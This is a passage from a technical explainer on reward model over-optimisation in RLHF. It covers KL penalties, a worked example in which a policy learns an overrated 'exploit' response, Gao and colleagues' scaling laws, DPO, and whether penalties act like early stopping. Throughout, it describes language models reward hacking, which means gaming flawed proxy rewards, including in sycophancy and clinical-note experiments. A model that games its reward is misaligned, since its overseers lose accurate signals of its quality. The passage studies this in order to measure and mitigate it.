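The reward model correctly scores 9,999 of every 10,000 responses from the SFT model. Across all of the SFT model's responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward, so it easily meets Laidlaw and colleagues' condition for a good proxy.

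With β at 1, the three multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 148. Multiplying them by the SFT probabilities gives 0.900, 0.272 and 0.015, which add up to Z = 1.186. Dividing by Z gives the exploit a probability of about 1.3%. The average true reward is 0.229 − 5 × 0.0125, or 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the SFT model. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 22,026, and the exploit's probability is 57%. The table gives the best penalised policy for several values of β.

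| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.3% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 62.4% | 28.9% | 8.8% | 0.73 | −0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 3.06 | −2.68 | 4.77 |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 4.2% | 92.7% | 4.68 | −4.59 | 8.33 |

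In the Bayesian reading, the SFT model sets prior odds of 9,000 to 1 against the exploit compared with the ordinary response. At β = 1, the evidence favours the exploit by 148 to 1, leaving odds of about 61 to 1 against it. Halving β squares the evidence to 22,026 to 1, and the odds become about 2.4 to 1 in the exploit's favour.

The protection can therefore fail abruptly. Going from β = 2 to β = 1 raises the true reward slightly, which might encourage a developer to halve β again. That would lower the true reward by 2.8 points while raising the proxy reward tenfold. The KL divergence jumps as well. As 1/β increases, the best policy's divergence grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of its rewards, according to a formula in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026). The variance is 0.46 at β = 1 and 5.2 at β = 0.5, where the policy alternates between responses with very different scores.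 The divergence is therefore growing about 23 times as fast at β = 0.5 as at β = 1.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar model, with one good output and many rare bad ones that an automated judge overrates. Let ε be the total probability of the bad outputs under the original model, and γ the margin by which they outscore the good one. The bad outputs then make up at least half of the best penalised policy's responses when

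$$\beta \le \frac{\gamma}{\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}$$

With a margin of 5 and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the threshold for β is 0.54. If the bad outputs were 10,000 times rarer, at 1 in 100 million, the threshold would fall only to 0.27, because it depends on the logarithm of ε. Even for an extremely rare exploit, β must therefore be fairly large compared with the exploit's excess score to stop the optimiser from promoting it.

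Rare errors are also hard to find in advance. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, Dandapanthula and colleagues used expert labels to correct a judge before training a model against it. When the experts labelled typical outputs from the original model, the corrected judge still led to reward hacking. Labelling a sample that gave more weight to unlikely outputs reduced the reward hacking.

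A real policy might not find the exploit either. PPO can reinforce only the responses it samples, and it would probably never sample one with a probability of 1 in 100 million. It would sample the exploit if the probability were 1 in 10,000. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses, which would include about 200 exploits at that rate even if the policy never changed.

The three-response example exaggerates how sharp the change is likely to be in practice. A real reward model presumably has many errors of different sizes, and the policy would start to exploit them at different values of β, which could make the decline more gradual. But the decline can occur even with a perfect optimiser. Khalaf and colleagues plot the true reward of the exact optimum for a flawed proxy, and it rises and then collapses as the penalty weakens. They call the turning point the *hacking threshold*,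 which is at a β of about 1.15 in the three-response example.

### A bound on the reward error

The same algebra also gives a guarantee for any policy, including one that training has left far from π*. The earlier result was that J(π) can't exceed β log Z(x), and it holds whatever function we use as the reward. So let the "reward" be λ times the reward model's error, r − r*, where λ is any positive number, and set β to 1:

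$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - r^*] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda (r - r^*)}\right]$$

Rearranging gives a limit on how much the scores overstate the policy's true reward, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - r^*] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda (r - r^*)}\right]}{\lambda}$$

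This is a form of the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which Dymetman calls the Gibbs variational principle. The inequality holds for every positive λ, so we can use whichever λ gives the lowest bound. In the three-response example at β = 1, the policy's average error is 0.13 and the bound is 0.26. At β = 0.5, the error is 5.73 and the bound is 5.92, so the bound is almost exact in the case where the policy does worst.

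If the errors under the SFT model are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, the best choice of λ reduces the bound to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - r^*] \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})}$$

If s is 0.5, the average error is at most 1 for a policy 2 nats from the SFT model and at most 2 for a policy 8 nats away.

The bound assumes that large overestimates are very rare among the SFT model's own responses. The probability of an overestimate greater than t has to shrink roughly exponentially as t grows. Otherwise the average of exp(λ · error) is infinite for every λ, and the bound gives no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) raises this problem of heavy-tailed errors. A similar bound that uses the chi-squared divergence requires only that the errors have finite variance.

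Checking the assumption from data is difficult because the average depends mostly on responses that a sample is likely to miss. In the three-response example with λ at 1, the average of exp(error) is 3.2, and the exploit contributes 2.2 of that. If people checked 1,000 responses from the SFT model, there would be a 90% chance that none of them was the exploit. In that case the reward model would appear to make no errors, and the estimated bound would be zero for any policy at any finite distance.

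### Exploitation, diversity and fluency

People credit the KL penalty with limiting exploitation of the reward model and keeping responses varied and fluent. These effects have different causes, and a policy can have one without the others. We can see this by removing either of the penalty's two terms, the entropy bonus or the reference model's log probability, from the three-response example.

Using the entropy bonus alone is equivalent to penalising distance from a reference that gives every response the same probability. At β = 1, the best policy would then write the exploit 98% of the time, because unusual responses incur no extra penalty. With the log-probability term alone, the best policy always writes the response with the highest r + β log π_SFT, which is the ordinary one at β = 1 and the exploit at β = 0.5. The log-probability term therefore protects against the exploit when β is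 large enough, but the entropy bonus is needed to preserve variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best penalised policy gives every response a non-zero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. The proof is correct, but a non-zero probability can be too small to matter in practice. At β = 0.1, the probability of the ordinary response in the example is less than two in a billion billion.

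A β low enough to permit exploitation is usually still high enough to keep the output fluent, because gibberish is much less probable than a fluent exploit under the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model gives each token of a 24-token passage a probability of 1 in 5 if the passage is fluent, and 1 in 1,000 if it is gibberish. The log probabilities then differ by 127 nats. If the gibberish passage earned 5 points more reward, β would have to be below about 0.04 for it to become more likely than the fluent one. In the three-response example, the exploit becomes more likely than the ordinary response once β falls below 0.55.

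Fluency eventually declines as the KL divergence grows. When Ziegler and colleagues allowed a larger divergence in their experiments on generating cheerful text, the policy earned a higher reward but wrote less naturally.

Preserving diversity can conflict with limiting exploitation. The penalty holds back both the exploit and unusual good answers because the SFT model rarely writes either. To preserve those answers, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of high-scoring responses that the reference model rarely writes, until they are as probable as a more common high-scoring response. They report more varied output with no loss of quality. But the method relies on high scores being correct. If it counted any score of 1 or more as good, and made the exploit as probable as the good response, the exploit's share at β = 1 would rise from 1.3% to about 19%.

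## What happens to true quality as the policy moves away?

Two OpenAI projects tested whether the true reward of real language models rises and then collapses, as it does in the three-response example. The first used human judgements of the policies, and the second used scores from a gold reward model.

### Summaries that people judged

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several summarisation policies against an earlier version of their final reward model, giving each policy a different KL coefficient. Contractors then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then got worse, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the contractors' choices.

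"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes samples from a policy 250 nats from the SFT model. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so this is more than 5 nats per token, and a typical token was about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees" the hobby, "negatively effecting" his fitness, and ended with a misspelt, sweary plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent use the same phrases in the same order. The summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

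The plea for help may come from a bias that the researchers found in a later reward model of the same size, 1.3 billion parameters. They tested it on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the posters were not asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised its score about 66% of the time. With the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, the same addition lowered the score 74.5% of the time.

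The reward model was more reliable at moderate distances. The 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with contractors on 70% of pairs of summaries from the SFT model and 62% of pairs from the final policy. But the contractors' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the final policy's pairs were probably just harder to judge.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Stiennon and colleagues' curve is based on human judgements, but it covers only one task and one reward model. Fitting a formula to such a curve takes many precise measurements, and human comparisons are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy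 reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against each proxy, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold model's scores along the way. They shifted the scores so that the SFT model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They turned off the KL penalty, except in a separate test of the penalty.

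With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. The paper gives the answers that best-of-n sampling selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
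| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer the proxy scores highest out of ten is right, but the one it scores highest out of a hundred is a wrong answer that it overrates. Scores for a single question are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows a weakness of the method. The gold model is an imperfect model of human judgement, and the experiment treats its scores as correct even when they are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves don't capture any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

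### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, but it still makes high-scoring responses more likely. We can calculate its KL divergence from the original model without running anything. Rank all the original model's responses by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere. For a response at u to win, the other n − 1 must all rank below it, which has a probability of uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. Best-of-n sampling therefore makes a response at u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners:

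$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the winning response. The divergence is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so this increase of about four nats requires sixty times as many responses.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a prompt has two possible responses, each with a probability of 50%, best-of-1,000 almost always returns the better one. The true divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9. For long responses, which rarely repeat, the formula should be close.

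### Two scaling laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, at least for small changes, so d is closer to what we would ordinarily call distance. They found that these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

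Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each reward model. This β is not the KL coefficient, which was zero in these runs. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the score peaks.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

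In an invented example, α is 1 for both methods, and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.5, about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. The formulas also give the KL divergence at which the gain falls back to zero and the policy is no better than the SFT model. For best-of-n sampling this is always four times the KL divergence at the peak, here 25 nats. For reinforcement learning it is e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak, here 148 nats.

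The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the law predicted the gold scores well. They also checked that the reinforcement learning law extrapolates from small distances to larger ones, but they had chosen its form after seeing the full curves. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to the SFT model, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores.

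### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

Larger reward models could be optimised further before true quality began to fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α worked for every reward model, and β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A small fall in β has a large effect because the position of the peak depends exponentially on 1/β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's size.

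More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while making four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference. The fitted constants showed no clear trend as the amount of data increased. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whether they reach that loss through larger size or more data.

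Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model's flaws sooner, as a more capable model might have. Gao and colleagues compared only these two policy sizes.

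### Why equal KL does not mean equal over-optimisation

At a given KL divergence, best-of-n sampling gained more and over-optimised more than reinforcement learning. PPO had to move much farther to reach its peak in true quality, but that peak was higher. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that when PPO and best-of-n sampling earned the same average proxy reward, contractors rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO policy was farther from the SFT model.

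Part of the explanation is that a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose that 1% of the SFT model's responses open with "Sure", and that training produces a policy that always opens that way but is otherwise the same. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is log 100, or 4.6 nats, yet the proxy and true rewards may both be unchanged. Best-of-n sampling can't drift like this, because it changes probabilities only according to the proxy's ranking, and it makes no response more than n times as likely. Choosing the best of 100 responses gives a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. PPO's small steps add up, and without a penalty the policy's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

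Two policies can differ for reasons other than drift, even if all their divergence goes towards raising the score, as the three-response example shows. In that example, best-of-1,000 sampling and the best penalised policy with a KL coefficient of 0.56 both have an exact KL divergence of about 2.65 nats.

| Policy | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 10% | 1.38 | 0.43 |
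| Best penalised policy | 34% | 1.94 | −1.41 |

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it would treat the exploit the same way if its score were 1.1 instead of 5. The penalised policy also depends on the size of the scores, so an extreme error does more damage.

Developers therefore can't use a safe KL limit found with one method to set the limit for another. If best-of-n sampling peaks at 6 nats for some reward model, a developer who stopped PPO at 6 nats might give up most of the available gain. Gao and colleagues got regular, predictable curves when they plotted results against KL divergence within one method. They found the proxy score more useful for comparing methods, because the curves for PPO and best-of-n sampling look much more alike when plotted against it.

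### Does the rise and fall appear elsewhere?

The same rise and fall in true quality appears in many settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it for standard best-of-n sampling as n grew. The paper also trained a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that a response was unfamiliar. When this error was subtracted from the reward score, quality kept improving as n grew. This supports the argument that reward models are less accurate on responses unlike their training data, since penalising unfamiliar responses would not have helped if the errors were spread evenly. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that choosing among more candidate actions increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high.

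*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the gold-model experiment for PPO with openly available models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 and 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the researchers retrained the reward model on the latest policy's responses, which should help according to Gao and colleagues' law. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but had not disappeared by the fourth.

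Over-optimisation is less obvious in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit and, in its original form, never samples from the policy during training. Rearranging the formula for the best KL-penalised policy shows that if a policy π is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal the KL coefficient times log(π/π_SFT), plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on human comparisons.

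Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, nevertheless found the same pattern. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with seven KL coefficients each, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports similar curves, measured with a gold reward model, and avoids the decline with a reweighted loss that keeps the KL divergence low.

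### How well the formulas and trends have held up

The evidence for the exact formulas is weaker than the evidence that true quality rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted Rafailov and colleagues' win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so those experiments don't distinguish between the two laws. *RePO* (2025) fitted the reinforcement learning law to a method with no reference model, replacing d with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses. The law's two adjustable constants are enough to fit many curves that rise and then fall. If it fits whatever quantity is on the horizontal axis, a good fit is weak evidence about KL divergence in particular.

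The benefit of larger reward models has held. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with a version of DPO that keeps collecting new pairs of stories from the current policy. Judge models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose between the stories in each pair, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policies. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The gold ratings need some caution, because in one run 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line, which would surely have bothered a person reading several of them.

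Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing law for data. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with a standard deviation of σ, and a reward model learns about them from M comparisons. For a policy K nats from the original model, the gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

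where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K comes from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, this time applied to the true reward instead of the reward model's error. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. Moving farther than about log(pM) nats therefore can't help. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the limit is 7.6 nats, and ten times as much data raises it by only 2.3.

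To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and used best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M) (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), but growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). The test did not involve human preferences or PPO training. The theory also treats responses as unrelated, whereas a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones. Because the theory bounds what the best possible use of the data could achieve, it explains why the peak is limited but not why the true reward falls afterwards.

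Evidence on how policy size affects over-optimisation is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model over-optimised most. But in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so this may reflect the known weakness of small reward models. By contrast, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when the judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies received higher ratings. The peaks are measured in training steps, so they don't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of different sizes peak at the same KL divergence. A larger policy may reach that divergence in fewer steps.

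Raychev and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating. The KL divergence at the best point was 0.06 for the strongest penalty and 0.89 for the weakest. If those figures are nats per response, even the run with the weakest penalty stayed very close to the reference model, and the experiment may have covered only the part of the curve where the gold rating is still rising.

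## Does the penalty improve the result, or only stop training sooner?

True quality rises and then falls as a policy moves away from the SFT model, but a penalty on distance may not improve the result. A developer could instead train without a penalty, monitor the KL divergence and halt the run at the same divergence the penalised policy reaches. If the halted policy is as good as the penalised one, the penalty has only the same effect as stopping early.

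Researchers can test this by training with several KL coefficients, including zero, and plotting each run's true reward against its KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model. If the penalty improves the policy, penalised runs will have a higher true reward at the same divergence. If it only stops training sooner, the curves will coincide, and those with a stronger penalty will end at a lower divergence.

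### A test with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues made this plot in their gold-model experiments, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With the stronger penalties, the KL divergence levelled off because the extra reward no longer outweighed the penalty for diverging further. But the gold scores of all the runs lay on one curve, and they described the penalty's effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping".

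At the same KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it but the same gold scores, so all of the extra proxy reward was overestimation. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments.

A wider gap is not very surprising, because the best penalised policy is the one with the highest proxy reward among all policies at a given KL divergence from the SFT model, and nothing in the objective favours true reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that restricting the set of policies does not correct the faulty proxy being maximised. A penalty can also remove useless drift, such as a habit of opening every answer with "Sure", which should raise both rewards at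 a given divergence. In this experiment, either there was little such drift to remove, or removing it let the policy diverge in ways that exploited the proxy's errors instead.

Gao and colleagues were cautious about the result. They mostly used default settings for PPO, and had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to these settings. They also based the finding on the overlap of the plotted curves, without quantifying the match.

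Even in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, PPO's objective implicitly penalised moving away from a recent version of the policy, so the policy diverged from the SFT model much more slowly. They did not know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. Their experiment therefore tests what a KL penalty adds to PPO, and it might add more to an algorithm without this implicit penalty.

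Lambert takes the opposite view, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance.

### Why the optimiser matters

In theory, stopping and penalising can be exactly equivalent. Suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(s·r), where s is the step size and r the proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An idealised method called natural policy gradient does this when the policy can adjust every probability separately. After k steps from the SFT model, with no penalty, the policy is

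$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{k s\, r(x,y)}$$

Taking k unpenalised steps of size s produces the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β = 1/(ks). For example, ten steps of size 0.1 give the same policy as a penalty with β = 1.

Plain policy gradient takes a different path, because the size of each response's update also depends on how often the policy already writes that response. In the earlier example of a prompt with three possible responses, the SFT model writes the good response 10% of the time and the exploit once in 10,000. With exact gradients and no penalty, the good response becomes dominant long before the exploit's probability starts to grow. The table compares this run, stopped at 2.2 nats, with the best penalised policy at the same distance.

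| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, stopped | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0.005% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best penalised policy, β = 0.58 | 44.7% | 27.8% | 27.5% | 1.65 | −1.10 |

The penalised policy has the higher proxy reward and a much lower true reward, an extreme version of the gap that Gao and colleagues measured. The example is biased in favour of early stopping because it assumes that the penalised run reaches its optimum. A short penalised run would also miss the exploit, and an unpenalised run would eventually find it if it lasted thousands of times longer. But the example shows that two policies at the same KL divergence from the same SFT model can differ greatly in quality.

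The path that training takes can also do harm when the reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem with a single prompt, where the starting model writes a best possible response at least one time in six. Plain policy gradient first makes that response extremely rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs an enormous number of steps to recover it. A KL penalty weak enough to let the policy end up near the best response doesn't prevent this, because it pulls back strongly only after that response has almost disappeared.

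### Sweeps of the KL coefficient

The InstructGPT results seem at first to contradict the early-stopping interpretation. The researchers trained policies with a range of KL coefficients, and contractors rated the outputs from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. If the reward model's scores kept their original scale, a coefficient of 2 means that each extra nat of KL divergence must improve the outputs enough for the reward model to predict that people would prefer them to the old ones 88% of the time. At 0.01 to 0.02, the required figure is at most 50.5%. The best penalty was therefore mild, but contractors still rated its outputs higher than those trained with no penalty.

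However, the InstructGPT policies all trained for the same number of episodes, so the sweep compares them at the end of the run. An unpenalised policy may have been just as good halfway through and then got worse. The sweep shows that a developer who fixes the length of training in advance should use some penalty. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result in the same setting.

The InstructGPT researchers also tested whether a stronger penalty, measured from the pretrained model, could replace the pretraining term in their objective and restore performance on standard language tasks. Even a coefficient of 2, 100 times their usual value, did not fully restore performance, and it sharply reduced the reward.

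Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran a similar sweep with openly available models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and responses for testing RLHF methods. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 PPO steps against a 44-million-parameter reward model, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward. They also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but significantly lowered the final gold score. A coefficient of 0.01 gave the best final score, although some over-optimisation remained.

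Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tried penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with an 8-billion-parameter policy. A 14-billion-parameter judge model scored its responses from 0 to 9, and a larger judge supplied the true reward. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every coefficient, with the training judge's scores rising while the larger judge's fell. Liu and colleagues call this consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding, and in both cases the penalty brought no measurable improvement. But if the penalty acts like early stopping, a strong enough one should stop the policy before the larger judge's scores fall. None of these did, so perhaps even 0.1 was too weak.

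### Early-stopped runs with and without a penalty

A better test of the early-stopping interpretation is to stop every run at a good point, including the unpenalised ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) did this on AlpacaFarm with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final comparison with the dataset's reference responses. The researchers trained each policy for up to 500 or 1,000 steps, stopping early based on its win rate during training.

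| Win rate against reference responses | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points. If the true reward depended only on KL divergence, all runs would follow the same curve, and stopping each one at its best point would make the penalty redundant. These results are evidence that the penalty can do more than stop training sooner, provided early stopping found the best point of the unpenalised runs.

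There is some reason to doubt that the penalty improved the result. The unpenalised 0.5-billion-parameter policy was no better than its SFT model, although a policy usually improves for a while before it declines. Its peak may have fallen between two evaluations, or the learning rate, which the researchers tuned only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, may have been too high for the smaller one.

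The penalised runs also had more chances to do well. Ackermann and colleagues tried five KL coefficients for each of the two smaller models and two for the largest, and reported the best. An unpenalised run has no coefficient to tune, so a little of the gain may be luck from choosing the best of several runs. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from supervised fine-tuning onwards, and the penalised policies won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons, a spread more than twice the 5.9-point gain from the penalty. Still, the gain appeared at all three sizes, and I know of no obvious reason why luck would favour the penalty each time.

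### Gradient regularisation

The last row of the table comes from a method that doesn't measure distance from the SFT model at all. Gradient regularisation penalises the steepness of the objective. If J(φ) is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters φ, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where the gradient ∇J shows how fast the average reward changes as the parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If one peak in the reward curves ten times as sharply as another, its gradient is ten times as large at the same distance from the top, and the penalty is 100 times as large. Training therefore favours flat peaks, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the score.

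Applying the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues instead compute the gradient, take a tiny trial step along it and compute the gradient again. They divide the difference between the two gradients by the size of the step to estimate the correction they need. In their experiments on mathematics problems, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

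The reason to expect more accurate scores on a flat peak is that similar responses usually deserve similar scores. If the reward model gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. Suppose that the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most b, and that a share p of the pairs a policy writes are similar but have scores more than K apart, where K is greater than b. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's average loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

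$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(b)\big)^2\, p$$

When b is 0.5, K is 3 and p is 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. Such pairs should be rarer on a flat peak, which reduces this source of error.

Some of their measurements support the link. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts, strong gradient regularisation brought the reward model's loss on the policy's responses below its starting value. They did not see this with a KL penalty. So the policy had moved away from the SFT model to a region where the reward model did better, although a lower loss could also mean that the pairs had become easier to tell apart.

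The proof assumes that responses vary continuously and that the distance between them can be measured sensibly, and neither assumption is straightforward for text. It also covers only sharp errors. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates long answers, the score rises by a steady 0.012 per token, so answers of similar length get similar scores. A policy could drift to 500-token answers without reaching a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might even steer a policy towards a flat but wrong peak, though they did not observe this.

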